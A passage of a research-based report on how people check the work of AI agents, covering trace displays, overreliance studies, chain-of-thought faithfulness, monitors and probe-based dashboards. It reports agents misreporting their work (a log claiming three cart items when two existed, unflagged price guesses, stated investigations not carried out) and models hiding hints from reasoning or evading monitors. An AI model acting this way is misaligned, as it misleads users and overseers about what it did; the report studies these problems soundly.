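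People's own ability made more difference. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People who were 55% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews reached 69% with its help, which was still worse than the AI alone. People who were 81% accurate at identifying birds reached 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

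*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. By October 2026, it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation.

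This is encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. We would also expect this association if explanations merely persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were. Both analyses measure overall performance, so display B would score higher than display A in both.

Recent experiments that separate right answers from wrong ones are less encouraging:

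- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model made people rely on predictions more, largely because they accepted more of the wrong ones. Their accuracy hardly changed.
- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Help that included the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but brought no significant gain where it was wrong.
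- *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that most of the benefit in a visual reasoning task came from the AI's prediction itself. The forms of additional information did not differ significantly from one another.

Users make better decisions when a display gives them something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation also reduced overreliance. The operators who chose between plans for unmanned vehicles also had outside information to check against.

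An explanation is therefore more likely to help people catch errors if it makes mistakes easy to see or leads people to independent evidence. Clarity and accuracy alone give a designer little reason to expect that it will help.

### Designing a sound test

A test of a display has to include enough wrong outputs to measure how many people catch. Suppose people catch 30% of an agent's errors without the display, and the designer hopes to raise this to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the groups with and without the display must each judge about 90 wrong outputs, and more if each person judges several. This takes about 450 outputs per group if the agent is wrong 20% of the time, and about 4,500 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

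Researchers can save money by making errors common, as Vasconcelos et al. and Buçinca et al. did, but frequent errors may keep people unusually alert. Researchers can instead recruit many people and show each of them very few errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment on permission prompts.

The time pressure should also match the real job, so a simulation should not pause while people read. If they would normally do other work at the same time, the test should include it.

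The essential comparison is with people who see the same outputs without the display. A group given an empty explanation would show whether the content matters, and a group working without the agent would show whether its advice causes mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues included a group without the agent and found that people did better alone on the meals the AI got wrong.

The results should give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs, along with the time people took, so that the designer can tell better judgment from suspicion of all outputs.

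## Checking the work of language-model agents

A language-model agent usually shows its user a trace, a record of its plan, stated reasoning, actions and sources. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, to find out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to an aquarium if they went four times a year. A trace for this task might contain the following.

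| Part of the trace | Example | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find the pass price, find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits, subtract | Whether the agent understood the request |
| Stated reasoning | "This page has no child's price, so I will estimate it" | Whether the agent ran into a problem |
| Actions | Opened the ticket page and chose a date | Whether it followed the plan |
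| Screenshots | The page with the prices | Whether the figures match the website |
| Sources | A link to the aquarium's own site | Whether the information is official |
| Final summary | "Passes would save you $140" | Whether the answer is plausible |

An agent can make different mistakes in different parts of a task. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that repairs a software bug. It might misunderstand the problem, forget to update the tests, open a security hole or remove an unrelated feature. A user who has checked such an agent once can't assume it will work the same way next time, because the output of language models varies and the websites and files they work on change.

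Step-by-step displays of this kind are common. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems, a mixture of commercial products and research prototypes, and found six recurring patterns:

- visible thoughts, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it
- a "watch mode", in which the user has to supervise the agent on sensitive pages such as a bank's
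- rules the user can write, for instance about when the agent must ask for approval
- a memory that the user can read and correct
- a sign that the agent is working in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

Watch mode can make the trace less complete. OpenAI's Operator normally took regular screenshots but stopped in this mode to protect the user's privacy, so anyone who reviewed the run later had less evidence about its most sensitive steps. Feng and colleagues also note that developers often show an agent's thoughts without being told to, because this makes a product easier to use, while few show whether the sandbox is still intact. They advise regulators to start with information that companies have little reason to volunteer.

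### Why people don't read the whole trace

A year after Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that at launch its model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. He wrote that the agent now often ran for minutes, hours or days.

Suppose an agent takes 300 steps in an hour, and a user needs ten seconds to read each step and compare it with the screenshot. Reading the trace takes 50 minutes, so delegating the work saves the user almost no time. With four such agents, every hour of work produces more than three hours of reading.

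Some people already run several agents routinely. In April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison counted 11 Claude Code sessions open on his computer after closing dozens more a few days earlier. He often leaves a session for an hour, and sometimes for a day or longer (Willison, 2026). When he returns, he has to rely on the trace, or on his memory of what he asked for, to work out where the agent has got to.

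Most people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to do something else while it worked. Nine of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study complained that Magentic-UI's text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful stages. One said it was hard to go back to a point they had missed.

### Mistakes in finished work

The participants in that study worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents. They ran three tasks at the same time, and could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser or try again. The results below leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

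| Task | Attempts completed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the aquarium task, the most common problem was that the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. This happened six times. Three people noticed, but none got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents could ask for different prices. Only two people noticed, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

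In the only failure with the pizza, the agent's log was wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two.

Many people looked mainly at the final answer or opened the details only if something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough.

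Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' instructions asked for all the recipes, but accepting five is reasonable for someone planning dinner. People also changed their requests as they went along, for instance when they saw something they liked on a menu. Even the aquarium question had more than one defensible answer, because ticket prices varied by day. The three people who noticed this wanted different calculations, such as an average or the weekend price. Better agents would make fewer errors, but users would still have to check whether the agent had answered the question they meant.

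### Three shorter versions of a trace

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues condensed traces in three ways:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, in order.
- A cited text gave the answer with a short justification, in which underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots.
- A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made.

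The researchers wrote these specifications by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false, marking a requirement as met if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The complete trace was available beside all three designs.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

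| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. Each design also had its own set of tasks, with only two wrong answers in each set, so the specification may have done better because the errors in its set were easier to spot. People also took longer with the specification, although the times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons. The ranking is therefore a hypothesis for further testing.

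People's written comments on their mistakes are more informative. Six people justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. The aquarium task shows how this can happen. Suppose a family pass costs $300, an adult's ticket $40 and a five-year-old's $25, while two-year-olds go free. Residents pay $5 less for each ticket.

| What the agent did | Cost of four visits | Saving with a pass |
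|---|---|---|
| Used the listed prices for non-residents | 4 × (2 × $40 + $25) = $420 | $120 |
| Guessed $30 for the child | 4 × (2 × $40 + $30) = $440 | $140 |
| Used the listed prices for residents | 4 × (2 × $35 + $20) = $360 | $60 |

A flowchart could be the same in all three cases: find the pass price, find the ticket prices, multiply by four, and subtract. These are the right steps in the right order, so a user who judges the process will approve of it. But the $140 answer is wrong because the agent carried out one step incorrectly, and the difference between $120 and $60 comes from a choice that may not appear as a step.

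Seeing the agent's process helps users notice when a step is missing. One participant rejected an answer after noticing that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, as the task required. People also became confused when they lost track of the process. They went back to the complete trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text. One participant found the specification's context "very torn apart".

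On average, participants liked the specification best and the complete Magentic-UI trace least. But the eight who also ranked the four displays by how useful they would be for checking put the complete trace first, because of its detail. Several people singled out the list of assumptions for praise.

### Assumptions and missing information

A list of an agent's actions is a poor guide to its assumptions, because an agent can assume something without clicking anything. The user may also be unable to guess what the agent assumed. Magentic-UI consistently treated the user as a Washington resident when it looked up the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page. For the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently treated the user as a non-resident. It seems to have taken the easiest route through each website. A line such as "assumes you don't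 live in Washington" would let the user correct the assumption without reading any of the steps.

The trace should also show what the agent looked for but did not find. If it shows only the facts that support an answer, users can miss that a price was guessed. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other designs gave an impression of "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

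The reason a requirement has no tick also matters. For example, a user might ask for a hotel that accepts dogs. If the hotel bans dogs on its website, the user should choose another, but if the website doesn't mention dogs, phoning the hotel may settle the question. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore distinguished contradicted requirements from unknown ones in their next design.

Asking the user about every assumption as it arises would cause constant interruptions, so listing the less important ones beside the answer is a good compromise. The list will still be incomplete if the agent, or the program that writes the list, does not detect that the agent has made a choice. Some participants became suspicious when they saw few assumptions or none. Others wondered whether there were better sources that the agent had never opened. One explained that people can check particular facts but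 not whether the search was complete.

### Quicker checks, the same errors

The final study combined the specification with the complete trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, left it unknown or contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence in the screenshots. The agent used GPT-5, a newer model than in the previous study.

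Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the linked design. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Ordinary trace | Linked design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
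| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught as many errors with the ordinary trace as with the new design, and overreliance was 46% with both. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new design only because people accepted two more correct answers.

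They did reject wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the linked design. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from a large saving to a slight delay, so the design may not save time. The rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, since its interval only just excludes zero. It is the more worrying result, though, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it again.

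The green ticks may be partly responsible. They were easy to see and repeated the agent's own claims, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. One participant complained that a tick made the system seem "100% confident". People also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Testing a version with the links but without the ticks would show whether the ticks do harm.

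The experiment may also have understated the value of the links. Participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. On the other hand, a real product would have to produce the highlights and requirements automatically, which would introduce errors.

### Looking something up in a trace

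*AgentGUI* reports a more favourable result for a different task. The interface offers four views of a run: a feed of thoughts and actions, a timeline of how long each activity took, a stream of terminal commands, and a technical log of every call to the model. Eight people used it to answer questions about one recorded run, and used the agent's ordinary dashboard to answer questions about another. The runs came from research tasks, such as training a program to classify medical images. A typical session had 14 or 15 questions on topics such as the agent's output files or how it had spent its time.

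With AgentGUI, people took an average of 90 seconds per question, compared with 145 with the ordinary dashboard, and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. One person scored only 50% with the ordinary dashboard, but this does not explain the whole difference in accuracy, because the other seven must have averaged about 84%. The biggest time saving, 74 seconds, was on questions about output files.

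These participants knew what to look for and, from the quiz, where in the interface to find it. The parent in the aquarium example doesn't know to ask where the child's price came from. A list of assumptions might prompt her to ask, and a better layout can then shorten her search for the answer. The two studies suggest that helping users navigate is easier than getting them to ask the right question.

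### The detail people ask for

For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 employees of a technology company what they wanted to see while an agent worked. Participants booked a holiday home or shopped online by typing requests to what they thought was an agent. A researcher in another room operated the website, and deliberately got stuck or chose the wrong option in some tasks.

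People wanted the agent's actions to be visible on the screen, but generally did not expect to watch them closely in real life. If they had left the agent to work alone, they wanted a short summary at the end. Several situations called for more:

- The agent had to make a choice that the request did not settle. One participant did not want to hear that the agent had clicked the only button on a page, but wanted its reasoning whenever there was a decision to make.
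- An action could have serious consequences, such as a payment or a message to another person.
- The user didn't know the website or the procedure. One person would want to follow every step of registering a bus card for the first time, even though little was at stake.
- The agent had departed from a plan the user had already seen.

Some also wanted to see the paths the agent had not taken, so they could send it back to where it went wrong instead of starting again. One suggested drawing the decisions as a tree.

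These requests are sensible, but an agent can report only the decisions it recognises, and what people say they want may not help them catch errors. Designers can at least try different ways for an agent to report its work. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, built AgentUXlab, a tool that lets designers set up these versions and run them on a website without writing code.

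### "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, software developers disagreed over one line of Claude Code's default view. Anthropic had changed it to show a count of the files the agent was reading, such as "Read 3 files", instead of their names.

Cherny explained on Hacker News that longer runs produced more output than people could take in, particularly in a terminal, which has little space and only one size of text. He said that Anthropic's staff had tried the new view for over a month and that most users preferred it. He described the aim as progressive disclosure.

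Several developers replied that the count left out what they needed. One asked how it helped him to know that Claude had read two files. Another, a chief technology officer, explained that files with "payment" in their names could belong to different parts of a business. He wanted to see the file names for the first few seconds to check that the agent was looking in the right place, then move on to other work. Others watched the names so they could interrupt the agent before it wasted time and money on the wrong files.

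Anthropic had suggested "verbose mode" to these users, but it originally showed far more than file names. The team cut it down to little more than the names and moved the remaining detail behind a keyboard shortcut. Many people in the discussion still thought that verbose mode produced a flood of text, and Cherny agreed that his team should probably have renamed it. One developer had meanwhile built a separate viewer that recovered the missing details from logs on the user's computer, according to Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents.

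People who comment on a forum are not a fair sample of users, so the argument doesn't prove that most people wanted the names back, but it does show a weakness of the count as a summary. Users can see from the count that the agent is busy, but not whether they should stop it. "Read 3 files in the billing folder" is almost as short and would let the chief technology officer notice if the agent was looking in the wrong place. Hidden detail is a greater obstacle for someone who uses a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, because they can't expand a section and skim it by eye.

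Anthropic later hid Claude Code's reasoning text by default too. In a post explaining the change, bcherny wrote that "most people don't look at it" and that leaving it out made the agent respond faster. Users could turn summaries of the reasoning back on. One developer in the earlier discussion did read the reasoning. He had often seen the model write that it needed to investigate something and then go ahead without doing so, and he stepped in when this happened.

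### The agent's own account of itself

That developer could compare a stated intention with the actions that followed. It is harder to check whether stated reasoning gives the real cause of an answer. A language model writes its reasoning one piece at a time, like the rest of its text, and this text can influence what it writes next. But most of the computation takes place in numbers inside the model, and the text may not describe them. Researchers call an account faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Feng and colleagues note that the benefits of visible thoughts depend on their faithfulness.

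*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested the faithfulness of models' explanations by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model gave one answer without the hint and switched to the suggested answer with it, the hint had evidently influenced the answer, so a faithful explanation would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a user reading the explanation would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that led to it.

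A model can use a hint to reach an answer without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that when a task is so difficult that a model can solve it only by working through it in writing, the important steps have to appear in the text, where a monitor can look for them. Stated reasoning may therefore be good evidence of how an agent did a long calculation but poor evidence of why it preferred one website to another.

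This protection would be weaker if a model learned to solve such problems without writing out the steps, because a monitor would have less to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how well today's oversight will work as AI systems become more capable, and what could weaken it.

People can also misread reasoning that does affect the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), changed individual steps in models' reasoning to find out which earlier steps influenced a later one. They then asked people to pick the influential step from four options. People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The text reads like a person's argument, so readers assume that each sentence leads to the next, but the model may have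 relied on something else.

Distinguishing what the agent writes from what other software records is therefore useful for everyday checking. A screenshot showing two items in a shopping cart is better evidence of its contents than the agent's statement that it added three. Designers can take file names, web addresses and payment details directly from the programs that handled them, and label the agent's explanations as its own account. The software records don't show the agent's reasons, but they can often show that the result is wrong.

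### A dashboard of what a chatbot infers

Another approach is to build the display from the model's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues did this for LLaMA2Chat-13B, a chatbot whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Their dashboard appears beside the conversation and shows the model's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which change as the user types.

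The readings come from probes, small programs that learn to recognise a piece of information in a model's internal activity. To train them, the researchers had language models play users with known characteristics, such as an older person or someone with a university education. They recorded the chatbot's activity during these conversations as long lists of numbers, and the probes learned which patterns went with which characteristic. The calculation is simple:

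probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the list of numbers, w contains a learned weight for each number, and b is a constant. The expression w · x is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight. If w · x + b is 2, the probability is 88%, and the dashboard shows a nearly full bar for that characteristic.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the chatbot might not use it. Chen and colleagues therefore also changed the internal activity in the direction associated with a characteristic:

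new activity = old activity + strength × direction

The chatbot's answers changed accordingly, which is evidence that its representation of the user affects what it writes. The dashboard's controls work the same way. A user who sees that the chatbot has misidentified her as a man can correct the setting without mentioning her gender in the conversation.

Nineteen people tried the chatbot on tasks such as planning a trip. They used it first without the dashboard, then with the readings, and then with the controls as well. They generally liked seeing the readings, and the controls made them feel more in charge. Some changed a setting, asked again, and discovered that the chatbot treated people differently. For example, its travel suggestions could depend on its estimate of the user's wealth. This would be hard to notice in an ordinary conversation, because each user sees only the answer meant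 for them.

The study was small and did not measure whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers. The readings can also be wrong. The training conversations came from role-playing language models, so a probe may have learned how those models portray older or poor people. A user who sees a wrong reading can't tell whether the error is in the chatbot's model of her or in the probe.

The dashboard also raises privacy concerns, and some participants were uneasy about what it showed. Users may not want a colleague to see the chatbot's guess about their income. If the company stores the readings, it has a profile of characteristics that the user never chose to disclose. Turning the dashboard off would hide the guess from the colleague, but the chatbot would still make it. A safer design might hide the readings until the user asks for them and delete them after the conversation.

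Later work has looked for many more kinds of information. *Monitor* (2024), an interface from the research organisation Transluce, shows which concepts are active as a model writes an answer. In one demonstration, a model wrongly claimed that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Nothing in the answer suggested why, but the display showed activity connected with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model answered correctly.

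*Persona Vectors* (2025), from researchers working with Anthropic, identifies directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up. Software can track these directions during a conversation. A display based on the second trait might show when an agent guessed the child's ticket price. Designers would have to test such a warning with people checking real traces and measure how often it appeared when the agent had made nothing up.
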